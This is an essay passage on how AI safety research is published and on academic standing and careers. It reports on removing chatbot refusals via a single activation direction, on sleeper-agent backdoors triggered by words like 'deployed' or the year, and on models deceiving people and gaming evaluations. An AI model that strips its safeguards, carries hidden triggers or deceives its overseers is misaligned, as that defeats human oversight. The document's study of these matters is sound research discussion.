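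The argument resumed in June 2012, when Alyssa Vance posted eleven reasons on LessWrong why academic papers were a terrible way to discuss the subject. She wrote that publication took months or years, that hardly anyone read most papers, and that people outside universities might have to pay $30 or more to read one. She also couldn't remember a paper ever persuading her of an informal philosophical argument.

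Muehlhauser replied that nobody at the institute used papers for discussion. They talked in person and by email, then wrote papers to reach people they couldn't reach by easier methods. Famous scientists receive so many grand theories from strangers that many read only what has passed peer review. He named two people who had become interested in existential risk through "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper by Bostrom. One of them, Jason Matheny, later became head of RAND, a think tank that advises the US government. One reader like that may matter more than a thousand others, which is another reason not to measure reach by counting readers. But Bostrom also put his papers on his website, and Muehlhauser thought far more people read them there than in journals. Matheny's case is therefore better evidence for writing papers than for publishing them in journals.

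### What preprints have changed

Vance and Muehlhauser were mostly comparing websites with journals, but a machine learning researcher can now post a preprint, write a blog post about it and also submit the paper to a conference. Anyone can read all three for free. The table compares publication delays, using NeurIPS's 2025 timetable for the conference. The journal figure is Muehlhauser's from 2011, so it is only a rough guide.

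| Channel | Delay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Usually minutes, with comments within hours | Mostly the author |
| arXiv | Usually days, sometimes weeks | Volunteer moderators |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Four months to a decision, six and a half to the conference | Reviewers and the programme committee |
| Journal | Four months to two years | Reviewers and an editor |

For most technical work, then, delay is no longer a reason to avoid writing papers. It matters only for readers who wait for peer review, and there can't be many of those in machine learning. The complaint about endless changes after acceptance is also mostly out of date, because conferences ask for little more than a corrected final version. But writing a paper still takes time and expertise, as Muehlhauser pointed out in 2011. Reviewers can also still dislike new ideas, though they can no longer keep a paper from being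 read.

His point about established academics has held up best. An outsider still gains a lot from a co-author who knows a field's vocabulary and whose name people in it recognise. Readers who replied to him in 2011 discussed the example of Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about a century old, on arXiv in 2002 and 2003. The prize for solving it came only in 2010, because the rules required a solution to stand unchallenged in peer-reviewed form for some years, but mathematicians had been studying the proof long before then. Perelman was already a respected mathematician, though, and one reader wondered whether anyone would have noticed the same proof from someone unknown.

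Papers are getting harder to notice. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and attributes part of the increase to AI tools (*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris 2026). It has between 150 and 300 volunteer moderators, according to Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026). About 1,300 papers arrive each day, or four to nine per moderator. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says that a few authors who submit many poor papers are delaying the good ones by days to weeks, according to IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026).

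Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two papers a month. The Insider (2026) reports that a joint paper counts only against the author who uploads it, so few safety researchers will run into the limit. The growth of arXiv's artificial intelligence section is a bigger problem for them, because submissions have risen more than sixfold in two years. A reader who still has time for the same number of titles is now less than a sixth as likely to see any given new paper. Readers who cannot keep up have to rely on recommendations from colleagues, newsletters, social media and forums, so a preprint increasingly needs something like a blog post to be noticed.

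### Work that does not look like a paper

A preprint server is also less open than a forum. Moderators at arXiv want work that would interest professional researchers, and usually turn away things like course projects and proposals for future research. When some LessWrong users tried to move their posts there, moderators rejected several that were apparently converted in a hurry, but accepted others, including some with rather amateurish formatting.

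People disagree about how much rewriting it takes to turn a forum post into a paper. One user thought that a post which already read like a research article might need less than an hour, while another suspected that work with less than about 100 hours of research behind it was not really welcome on arXiv. David Manheim, a researcher who writes for both journals and forums, had worked on two conversions. Both needed substantial rewriting and expansion, and he thought they were worth it.

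In October 2025 arXiv tightened its rules, announcing in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting a new result. Authors have to show proof of acceptance, and without it arXiv will probably reject the paper, according to The Decoder. arXiv made the change because it was receiving so many of these papers, many written with AI.

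This brings back the old delay for the kind of work the Singularity Institute did. Researchers can still post a new experiment within days, but someone with a new argument about why advanced AI might escape control, and no experiment or theorem, may have to wait months for a conference first or publish it elsewhere. Stanford's library suggests that Stanford authors use the Stanford Digital Repository, which immediately gives a paper a permanent identifier. That makes the paper easy to cite, but it doesn't bring in the people who read arXiv every morning.

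### Krueger's complaint and Byrnes's reply

By 2023 preprints had dealt with most of the old objections, but much safety research still appeared only on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. David Krueger, now a professor in Montreal, thought this was a mistake. He had been urging safety researchers who worked neither in academia nor at companies building large models to write up their work for machine learning conferences. They told him that it was a lot of work and everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that none of them had the time, energy or motivation.

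Krueger answered that they were ignoring people they did not know, some of whom might have the expertise they lacked, and that more machine learning researchers were becoming interested in safety as AI improved. He said that anyone who did not know how to write papers could learn, or hire someone who did. If nobody was motivated, he suggested, perhaps funders should pay only for work that outsiders could follow. He also offered what he called a cynical thought, that leaving research unpublished protects the people who did it, because newcomers have to come and talk to them and nobody more skilled shows that the work is wrong.

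The moat was the weakest part of Krueger's argument, as several readers told him. Anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, and some people find a post easier to read than a paper. But outsiders did not always find the posts readable. One reader had shown LessWrong posts to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found too little code or mathematics to judge whether the argument was wrong. This is only one person's experience, but these were the people Krueger wanted to reach.

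Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain might inform the design of AI, disagreed with Krueger. He had not written a peer-reviewed paper on alignment in two years of full-time work and had no plans to. He distinguished actual progress from legible signs of progress, and thought researchers already had strong incentives to spend too much time on the signs, which bring grants, jobs and status. He divided a researcher's time into figuring things out, explaining them to other people worried about existential risk, and explaining them to the machine learning community.

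Byrnes agreed that somebody should do the last of these, but he thought computer science departments already employed people who did it constantly and would spread good ideas. He guessed that for some projects, aiming for a conference would cut the time left for the other two activities by at least half, and that it might change which problems people chose. He thought machine learning researchers would be about as likely to read a blog post without the jargon, which would take far less time to write. If the seriousness of an academic paper was useful, a preprint would provide it without peer review.

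Byrnes cited his own experience as evidence. He wrote posts for neuroscientists, emailed them about their papers, and was confident that far more of them knew his ideas than if he had spent the same hours on journal articles. Researchers had sometimes told him that he might be the first person, apart from referees and their own circle, to read their peer-reviewed papers in detail. Manheim replied that Byrnes was unusually energetic about this and that most people would not do it. Byrnes also had a PhD, and strangers find it easier to ignore someone who has neither a doctorate nor publications.

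Manheim argued more generally that publication is a public good. The author does the work, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. He also thought that many forum posts should be clearer, and that reviewers would reject some of what their authors took for progress because somebody had already done it. Another reader gave a possible example, a LessWrong discussion that applied the mathematics of complex dynamics to language models as if nobody had tried it before.

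The public-good argument works less well against Byrnes than against an author who would otherwise spend the time on himself, because Byrnes puts the hours he saves into research that is also meant to benefit everyone. Suppose it takes 200 hours to turn a post into a paper, and the paper gains 20 serious readers whom the post would have missed. The paper is worth writing if it leads those readers, on average, to each do extra work worth more than 10 hours of the author's own research. A single new collaborator could easily contribute all 200 hours' worth, while 20 people who cite the paper and carry on as before would contribute almost nothing.

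Neither side had numbers for this, and the answer probably varies a lot between projects. Krueger is probably right about work such as experiments on language models, which already look like machine learning papers and which plenty of strangers could build on. Byrnes is probably right about early, speculative ideas that perhaps thirty people in the world could use, since all of them read the forum anyway. The division of labour he describes also needs academics. If good ideas reach machine learning through people in computer science departments, some safety researchers have a reason to take jobs there.

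### One finding in three places

A finding from 2024 shows how the channels can differ. Andy Arditi and several colleagues, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, studied how chatbots refuse harmful requests by comparing a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They found that refusal depended largely on a single direction in that activity, roughly one pattern among the many the model uses. The model mostly stopped refusing when they removed the pattern, and refused even harmless requests when they added it.

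Safety findings can reach people who don't want to make models safer. "Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction" appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 27 April 2024. Its obvious readers were other interpretability researchers in companies, nonprofits and universities, but hobbyists found it too. Within weeks some of them had released open-weight models with the refusals removed, and by mid-June there was a step-by-step guide on Hugging Face.

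The preprint followed on 17 June, seven weeks after the post and a few days after the guide. It covered 13 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. Academics who don't read LessWrong could now find the result where they normally search, and cite it without explaining to a reviewer what the Alignment Forum is. The team presented the paper at NeurIPS in December, more than seven months after the post. By then most specialists interested in the subject had probably seen it, but the conference also brought it to a few reviewers, who had to read it regardless of their interest, and to some attendees walking through the poster hall.

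The forum reached the people quickest to use the result, the preprint made it available to other researchers, and the conference did more for the authors' records than for their readership. Other findings may not spread this way. Nanda already had a large following, and anyone with a downloaded model could try the method in an afternoon. A theoretical argument by an unknown author might have got three comments on the forum and no wider attention, and the conference reviewers might have been the first strangers to read it closely.

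### Publishing in the same places without mixing

Krueger's advice assumes that papers at machine learning conferences reach people outside the group that wrote them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It studies AI safety and AI ethics, a neighbouring field concerned mainly with present harms such as bias and unfairness. Both fields publish at the main conferences, and some of their subjects overlap. For example, safety researchers try to understand what happens inside a model, and ethics researchers want companies to be able to explain a model's decisions to the people affected.

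The study began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed by its keywords, and labelled the authors by their papers. They then drew a network linking co-authors and left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people.

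Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. This is higher than the share for either safety authors (73.5%) or ethics authors (68.2%) alone. The three figures fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out every collaboration involving an author of mixed work, and such authors make up 51% of the network. The result would then mean that pure specialists in one field rarely write papers with pure specialists in the other, which is true but less striking than a split across the whole network.

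Other measures also suggest a real but moderate gap. Moving from co-author to co-author, one can get from a safety author to 16.9% of ethics authors within five steps. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels on the same network, the figure was 21.5%, so the divide removes about a fifth of the expected connections. They also stress that the links depend on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the share was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general, with a few people writing papers with many others.

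The study measures co-authorship, not readership, and a safety researcher may read ethics papers every week without ever writing one. It covers neither preprints nor forums, where some of that reading happens. It also doesn't measure the separation that matters most for catastrophic risk, which is between safety researchers and the people who build or regulate AI systems. It does show that two groups can publish on related problems at the same conferences for years and still work mostly apart. A conference paper lets strangers find the work but gives them no particular reason to look for it. An author who wants readers in another field may do better to find a co-author there than to aim for a more prestigious conference. A university is a fairly good place to find one because it has several departments on one campus.

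## Whom academic standing persuades

Most ministers, journalists and voters can't check a technical argument about AI, so they decide whether to believe it partly by who is making it. Academic standing is supposed to help them, but it can mean three different things: other researchers have reviewed the paper, the author holds a respected position, or the author has no financial interest in the conclusion.

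Research often has either peer review or independence from AI companies, but not both. A Google DeepMind paper accepted at NeurIPS has passed peer review, but it comes from a company with a stake in the subject. METR sells no AI models, but it publishes many of its results on its own website without peer review. It is also not fully independent, since, as Transformer notes, its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies.

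Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was a professor at the University of Toronto, but he was not independent of industry because he also worked part-time for Google from 2013. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Leaving did not add to his expertise, but it made it easier to believe that he was saying what he thought.

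Peer review probably does the least to persuade outsiders, because few of them know which conferences are hard to get into. It may also be losing value among researchers, because some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. According to Transformer, the problem is bad enough that ICML extended its ethics statement to condemn the practice.

### Krueger's case for a professorship

Soon after he got a tenure-track post at Cambridge, David Krueger argued in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021) for working as a professor. He thought any technical research he could do would have a fairly marginal effect on the risk, and that he could do more by influencing other people. He wanted a good platform for this, and gave several reasons why a university offered a better one than a company.

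Krueger began with status, writing that a tenure-track post at one of the top 20 universities ranks above a research scientist's post at a company. There are very few such university posts, and one reader replied that they are extremely hard to get. Krueger would have accepted a lower-ranked university, down to somewhere between the top 50 and the top 100, before reconsidering academia.

The comparison may also have shifted since 2021, because companies now build the systems that people want to know about. A nonprofit policy manager interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) complained that people assume AI companies have the best scientists and must therefore know what they are talking about. The manager was criticizing company research, but the complaint is also evidence that a company's name impresses people.

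Krueger then argued that many academics are suspicious of people who work for big technology companies, and see them to some extent as sell-outs or shills. He had doubts too, because no company had convinced him that it was committed to reducing the risk and knew how. A survey from the same year, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), supports a milder version of his claim. Machine learning researchers had a lot of trust in scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little in Facebook.

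His third reason was freedom to speak. Companies discourage much outspoken advocacy, and Krueger thought they were unlikely to support rules that threatened their core business. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said that most of their comments were about appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. When current and former employees of AI companies asked in June 2024 for a right to warn the public, the four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. But the limits are not absolute, and company employees signed another letter in 2026.

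The value of this freedom depends on what one wants to say. Krueger wanted to use it to argue for radical governance and to ally with critics of big technology companies, because he thought both were probably necessary. One reader found the platform argument the most persuasive part of his post but was unsure about that premise. Someone who thinks moderate rules would be enough could perhaps argue for them from inside a company that also wants them.

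Krueger's last reason was job security, since a university can hardly dismiss a tenured professor for an unpopular opinion. But he did not have tenure when he wrote this, and neither does anyone else in the first years of a tenure-track job. Colleagues can also punish someone without dismissing them. When Krueger later helped to interview AI researchers about very rapid AI progress, a PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a company thought academics avoided it because they feared losing funding.

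Freedom from an employer's interests is the strongest part of the argument, because it comes with a job at any university, famous or not. Status and security mostly come later, to the minority who succeed.

### What the public says about scientists

Most Americans trust scientists, although less than they did before the pandemic. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,111 adults how much confidence they had in various groups to "act in the best interests of the public". It found that 77% had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, including 28% who had a great deal. The total was almost the same a year earlier, but in January 2019 it was 86%, as Yeager reported in *The Public's Trust in Scientists Rises, Pew Poll Shows*.

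In a January survey by Research!America (2026), which campaigns for medical research, 83% of respondents said they trusted scientists to act in "your best interest", up five points in a year. The six-point difference from Pew's figure could come from wording or sampling, so small changes in either series mean little. In a review for *Nature*, Pearson (2026) found that the evidence does not show the general collapse of trust that many people believe has happened.

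But none of these questions is about professors. A research scientist at OpenAI is a scientist too, and may benefit from the same goodwill.

A more relevant survey is the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), though it calls for some caution because the institute campaigns for strict limits on AI. Its pollsters asked 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. The institute reports that 69% named AI researchers at universities and nonprofits or international bodies, while companies and their leaders scored much lower. The 69% covers several groups, so the share that chose university researchers was presumably smaller.

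The pollsters' own report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), also gives results by how well respondents scored on a test of what AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at universities and nonprofits, so academic standing made no difference to people who need to rely on somebody else's judgement. One in five of all respondents trusted nobody, as did 30% of those very concerned about AI's long-term impact.

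Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to TokenFeed. But people who don't trust a company to make these decisions can still believe what its scientists tell them. They may even find a company scientist's warning more convincing than a professor's, because it seems to go against her employer's interests.

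Distrust of companies does not lead Americans to prefer publicly funded research. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 52% supported industry funding of AI research, while 46.5% supported federal funding, which pays for much of what universities do. Federal funding also divided the parties more, with support from 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans, compared with 57% and 53% for industry funding. The survey found a partisan gap in trust in scientists as well. A professor's position may therefore help her less in winning Republican votes for a law than the national averages suggest.

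In a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran some years earlier, Americans trusted university researchers most to build AI, at 50%, but the military was only one point behind, according to Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019). All of these results also come from the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes trust in institutions to manage AI as uneven across the more than 30 countries it covers.

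All these surveys measure whom people would trust in general. A direct test would give randomly chosen people the same warning, tell some that it came from a professor and others that it came from a company scientist, and compare their opinions afterwards. Without such an experiment, the surveys show only that a university researcher starts with an advantage among people who already know something about AI.

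### What AI researchers find convincing

Machine learning researchers can judge a technical argument for themselves, so an author's academic position should matter less to them. A small pilot study in 2022 gives some support for this. About 28 authors, recruited at random from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences, read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

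Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, came first. But Stuart Russell, a far more famous Berkeley professor, did only about as well as John Schulman, one of the founders of OpenAI. The two lowest-ranked texts were by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who worked for a foundation and wrote more philosophically. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and disliked speculation and an emphasis on fear. They also wanted to hear from AI researchers, which Steinhardt and Schulman both are, though only Steinhardt is an academic.

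The study can't separate the effect of the author from the effect of the text. The eight pieces differed in length, date and style, and everyone read them in the same order. A commenter pointed out that the two most direct texts about extinction were among the least popular, so the researchers may have preferred a milder message. Still, the results suggest that someone who wants to persuade machine learning researchers should first do work they respect, either at a university or at a company.

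Outsiders to the field had a harder time persuading academics. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their reaction to people's suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. A professor who took up the subject could help change that, but she risked some of her own reputation.

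Bo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mainly about research with human subjects. Interviewees described distrust of both company and academic research. Several doubted the rigour or neutrality of company research. One, a nonprofit manager, thought companies had business reasons to make their models look robust, and preferred to fund university students, expecting more neutrality and ethical oversight there. A PhD student suspected the AI safety community of prejudice against academic research, because it thinks much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia. About 71% of survey participants worked in universities and only one interviewee worked in industry, so company researchers had little chance to respond to the doubts about their work.

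### Whether insiders know better

A speaker can be respected and independent but badly informed. People at the leading companies use new models months before anyone else and see which experiments fail. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) looked at a question on which this access might matter a great deal. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same faster, until progress no longer needs people.

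They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked for leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics, mostly PhD students. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

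The interviewees gave explanations both favourable and unfavourable to their own side. A researcher who had left one of the leading companies said that people inside them had watched AI overcome one objection after another. Company staff also discussed the subject regularly, encouraged by their leaders, whereas some academics had hardly thought about it. Academics have seen decades of promises about AI come to nothing, and peer review trains them to look for weaknesses. Participants from the companies acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

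The four former company staff had mixed views on how clear the path was. They knew the companies from the inside but no longer had the same incentives, so if inside knowledge settled the matter, they should have agreed with their old colleagues. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the group was so small and their doubts may have been why they left.

Evidence since then supports the insiders on the speed of progress. Some interviewees said the systems of the time could do software tasks that take a person an hour or two, and one company researcher assumed that this length would double every four months. In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which is about the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. That growth is at least as fast as he assumed. It doesn't show that an explosion will follow, which is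 what the two groups disagreed about most, and the companies have no data on future progress either.

So the academics were probably sceptical because they had less information about what AI could soon do, and possibly also because they had better judgement about how far to extrapolate. The evidence is too weak to say much more. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, and one person devised the categories for the answers.

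The divide also creates a problem for the platform argument. If academic standing persuades people, it also helps professors who say that the risk is exaggerated, and there may be more of them. An additional professor who takes the risk seriously could be especially valuable, because journalists and officials would otherwise hear mostly from her sceptical colleagues. But she would need to keep up with what the companies know, because her standing would also make her mistakes more convincing.

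### Three warnings and what followed

The Statement on AI Risk comes close to testing whether standing alone persuades people, because it contained no evidence and hardly any argument. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it on 30 May 2023. In one sentence, it called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The first two signatories listed were Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

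Just over a week later, the British government announced an international summit on AI safety. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

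Only the speech can be traced to the Statement with any confidence. ChatGPT had already made AI a major political subject, and in March thousands of people had signed an open letter calling for a pause in development. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, six days before the Statement appeared, and the official account of that meeting mentioned existential threats. Company leaders could therefore raise the subject with a prime minister without help from professors.

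No one can tell how much of the Statement's effect came from the professors who signed it and how much from the executives. If only executives had signed, they might have seemed to be advertising the power of their products, while professors alone might have seemed out of touch. Each group probably made the other more believable, but this is a guess.

In September 2026 Hinton briefed members of Congress. He had a Nobel Prize, no employer to protect and no job to lose, which is everything Krueger's argument requires. The most visible federal step that month was a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The accord came from the White House, not Congress, and the Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

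There is no good reason to credit Hinton with the accord. OpenAI had reported in August that its agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had publicly called for slower progress. The briefing could still matter if it changes how a few members vote next year, but that would be hard to detect. Formal advice such as the *International AI Safety Report* at least leaves a public text that officials can cite.

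Hinton is also a poor guide to what an ordinary professor could achieve. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, describes the public debate as dominated by a few powerful voices. A new assistant professor is much more likely to have the influence of a typical respondent than that of one of those voices.

Also in September 2026, more than 20 researchers from universities and companies signed a paper about a possible intelligence explosion. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This mix of authors partly answers the objection about inside knowledge, since the company scientists work close to the newest systems and the academics have less to gain from exaggeration. The paper does not show that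 academics in general have changed their minds, because people who disagreed with it would not have signed.

By early October the paper had received press coverage, but it was too soon to expect a law or a change in a company's plans that anyone could trace to it. The accord came in the same month, but the timing alone is not evidence of a connection. Unlike the 2023 sentence, the paper gives a date, so by the end of 2028 readers will have a better reason than the authors' job titles to believe or doubt their next warning.

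## What an academic career rewards

A professor's standing takes years to earn, and universities award it mainly for publications. If the papers that would reduce catastrophic risk are not the ones that win a permanent post, a researcher may have to spend much of her career writing other papers before she is free to choose her topics.

### From papers to a permanent post

A hiring committee in computer science may get several hundred applications for one post. Its members can't read every paper, so they start with what they can compare quickly: how many papers each applicant has at the leading conferences, which of them she led, how often other people cite them, and who wrote her references. Only the few applicants on the shortlist get a close reading and an interview.

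The university usually gives a new professor money to start a research group, but the money runs out within a few years, and then she has to pay her students from grants. In a typical application she describes a project and presents early results to show that it will probably work. The funder asks a panel of academics to score both the idea and her record. If she gets the grant, it pays for students, who write papers with her, and the papers support her next application. When she comes up for tenure, the outside experts judge her largely on the same papers.

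Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, who studied scientists at work in the 1970s, described this as a cycle of credibility. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) reviews later research and finds that publishing is still crucial to any academic career. Universities and funders have tried to give credit for other work, such as software, but they still rely heavily on paper and citation counts.

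The publication cycle favours projects that take months. Suppose a doctoral student has two years left before she applies for jobs. She could do six four-month projects, each with a 70% chance of producing a conference paper, or one two-year project with a 20% chance of a major result. The short projects would give her about four papers on average, and she would almost certainly get at least one. The long project would have an 80% chance of leaving her with nothing to show. If the major result would do fifty times as much to reduce AI risk as a typical paper, the long project would do more than twice as much on average (the equivalent of 10 typical papers against 4.2), but she would be risking her career by choosing it.

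Reviewers also want novelty. Careful replications are useful to anyone who plans to rely on the original experiment, but they are hard to publish at leading conferences. In machine learning, novelty often means a new algorithm that beats earlier ones on a standard test. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, thinks this leads the field to undervalue careful measurement and studies of how existing systems fail, which make up a good deal of safety research. David Krueger replied that many senior researchers also disagree with these priorities.

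### The objection from 2022

In March 2022, people on the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether these pressures help or harm safety research. PabloAMC (2022), in *The role of academia in AI Safety*, thought that on balance they help. He acknowledged that academia is bureaucratic, slow and obsessed with credentials, but wrote that having to publish makes people find concrete solutions to concrete problems and gives them feedback on their progress. He also thought the field depended too much on independent researchers and needed the experts and mentors that universities have.

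Simon Skade answered that publishing gives researchers the wrong aim. They study what they can do with current AI systems, although more advanced ones may be quite different. They also pick a piece of the problem they can solve quickly, instead of trying to understand what makes the whole problem hard. He called this "goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

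The objection holds even if every young researcher sincerely wants to reduce the risk, because the ones whose questions happen to suit a conference will get more of the jobs. They then train students, review papers and sit on hiring committees. After a generation or two, most people in the field may regard the publishable version of the problem as the problem itself. Lukas Gloor, another participant, pointed out that a watered-down problem can also mislead people into thinking that alignment is easier than it is.

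Suppose, for example, that a doctoral student wants to know whether a very capable AI could behave well whenever people test it, then act against them once they can no longer stop it. She has no such AI, so she makes a substitute by fine-tuning an open-weight model to lie when the prompt contains the word "deployed" and answer honestly otherwise. Because she knows when this model is lying, she can measure how often a lie detector is right.

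Her supervisor warns her that reviewers will want a comparison with other detectors. She tries three published ones, and the best is right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for hers. That result isn't enough for a paper, so she spends two months adjusting her method until it reaches 93%. She then repeats the test on two more models, and the conference accepts her paper on a new algorithm for detecting hidden behaviour.

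Each step was reasonable, but she has answered a different question from the one she started with. She planted the lying herself, whereas the worry is that models will lie without anyone intending it. Her model lies in response to a single word and does nothing to evade the detector. A detector that succeeds in this easy case may still fail on unintended lying, but failure even here would be a bad sign. Her most useful finding may therefore be that the best existing detector was wrong 11% of the time about a planted lie, and she would have struggled to publish that by itself.

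Universities are only partly to blame for this. In January 2024 a team led by Anthropic described training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The team planted the behaviour because it had no natural example to study, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove it. The student would probably have needed a substitute for a natural example wherever she worked, but she spent two months on beating the other detectors because of the conference.

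### Whether someone can make the problem concrete

PabloAMC accepted that some goodharting would happen, but thought this would be better than researchers hardly being able to measure their progress, as was then the case. He wrote that people always solve complicated problems by breaking them up, and that Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, made his breakthroughs in an academic way. Shannon is a better example of the value of rigorous papers than of universities, because he did his most famous work at Bell Labs, a telephone company's laboratory.

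Jaime Sevilla suggested that people worried about catastrophic risk should create a well-stated alignment problem with a way to score answers, and leave academics to solve it. Sevilla compared the problem to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers used in a yearly competition, and the solution to AlexNet, the University of Toronto neural network that won the competition by a wide margin in 2012.

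Steven Byrnes doubted that academics were better even at well-defined problems. He gave the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out step by step how a neural network computes its answers. He thought Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress in that field. Sevilla replied that academics had developed SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Both could be right, since Byrnes was talking about a much narrower subject.

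Byrnes also wrote that the field lacks agreed problems and methods because people are still looking for the right ones, not because anyone wants it that way. In a later comment on *The role of academia in AI Safety*, Gloor added that anyone who found a useful simplification of the problem might already have solved the hardest part. This is a serious difficulty for Sevilla's plan, because an academic can work on a good simplified problem once it exists but has little career incentive to spend three years looking for one.

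One part of Skade's objection has become weaker since 2022. He expected advanced AI not to use transformers, the design behind today's language models, so he thought most research on current systems would not be very useful. But the most capable systems are still language models. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes over 300 researchers discussing evidence that leading models already deceive people and game their evaluations. If the dangerous behaviour is appearing in current systems, a student who studies them is much closer to the core problem than she would have been four years ago. The other part of his objection still holds, because she can still choose the piece of the problem that is quickest to finish.

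### Growiec's eight rejections

Economists publish in journals instead of conferences, and one of them, Jakub Growiec, has described in detail what happened when he wrote about extinction. Growiec is a professor at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics who spent most of his career on growth theory. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much extinction risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth, and how much she would pay to avoid the risk. "P(doom)" is a common nickname for the probability that AI causes human extinction.

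In the paper's model, AI that can do all human work may make people enormously rich, or it may take control and kill them, immediately or later. Under realistic assumptions about how much people dislike risk, extra wealth is worth less to them the richer they get. The planner would therefore pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction, and if she could not reduce it to zero, she might prefer not to develop such AI. That preference could change only if well-being could keep rising without limit as people got richer, and even then she would pay a lot for safety. The paper concludes that the world spends far too little on safety research.

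Growiec (2025), in *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare*, reports that audiences at conferences and seminars received a paper on transformative AI well, but eight journals rejected it. Seven did so without sending it to reviewers, including *Futures*, a journal about anticipating the future, whose editors replied that the topic was outside its scope. The eighth sent it to two reviewers, who complained that its probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support. One reviewer also objected that the definition of alignment was too abstract, with no practical way to achieve it, and that it was too absolute to assume an AI takeover would be irreversible.

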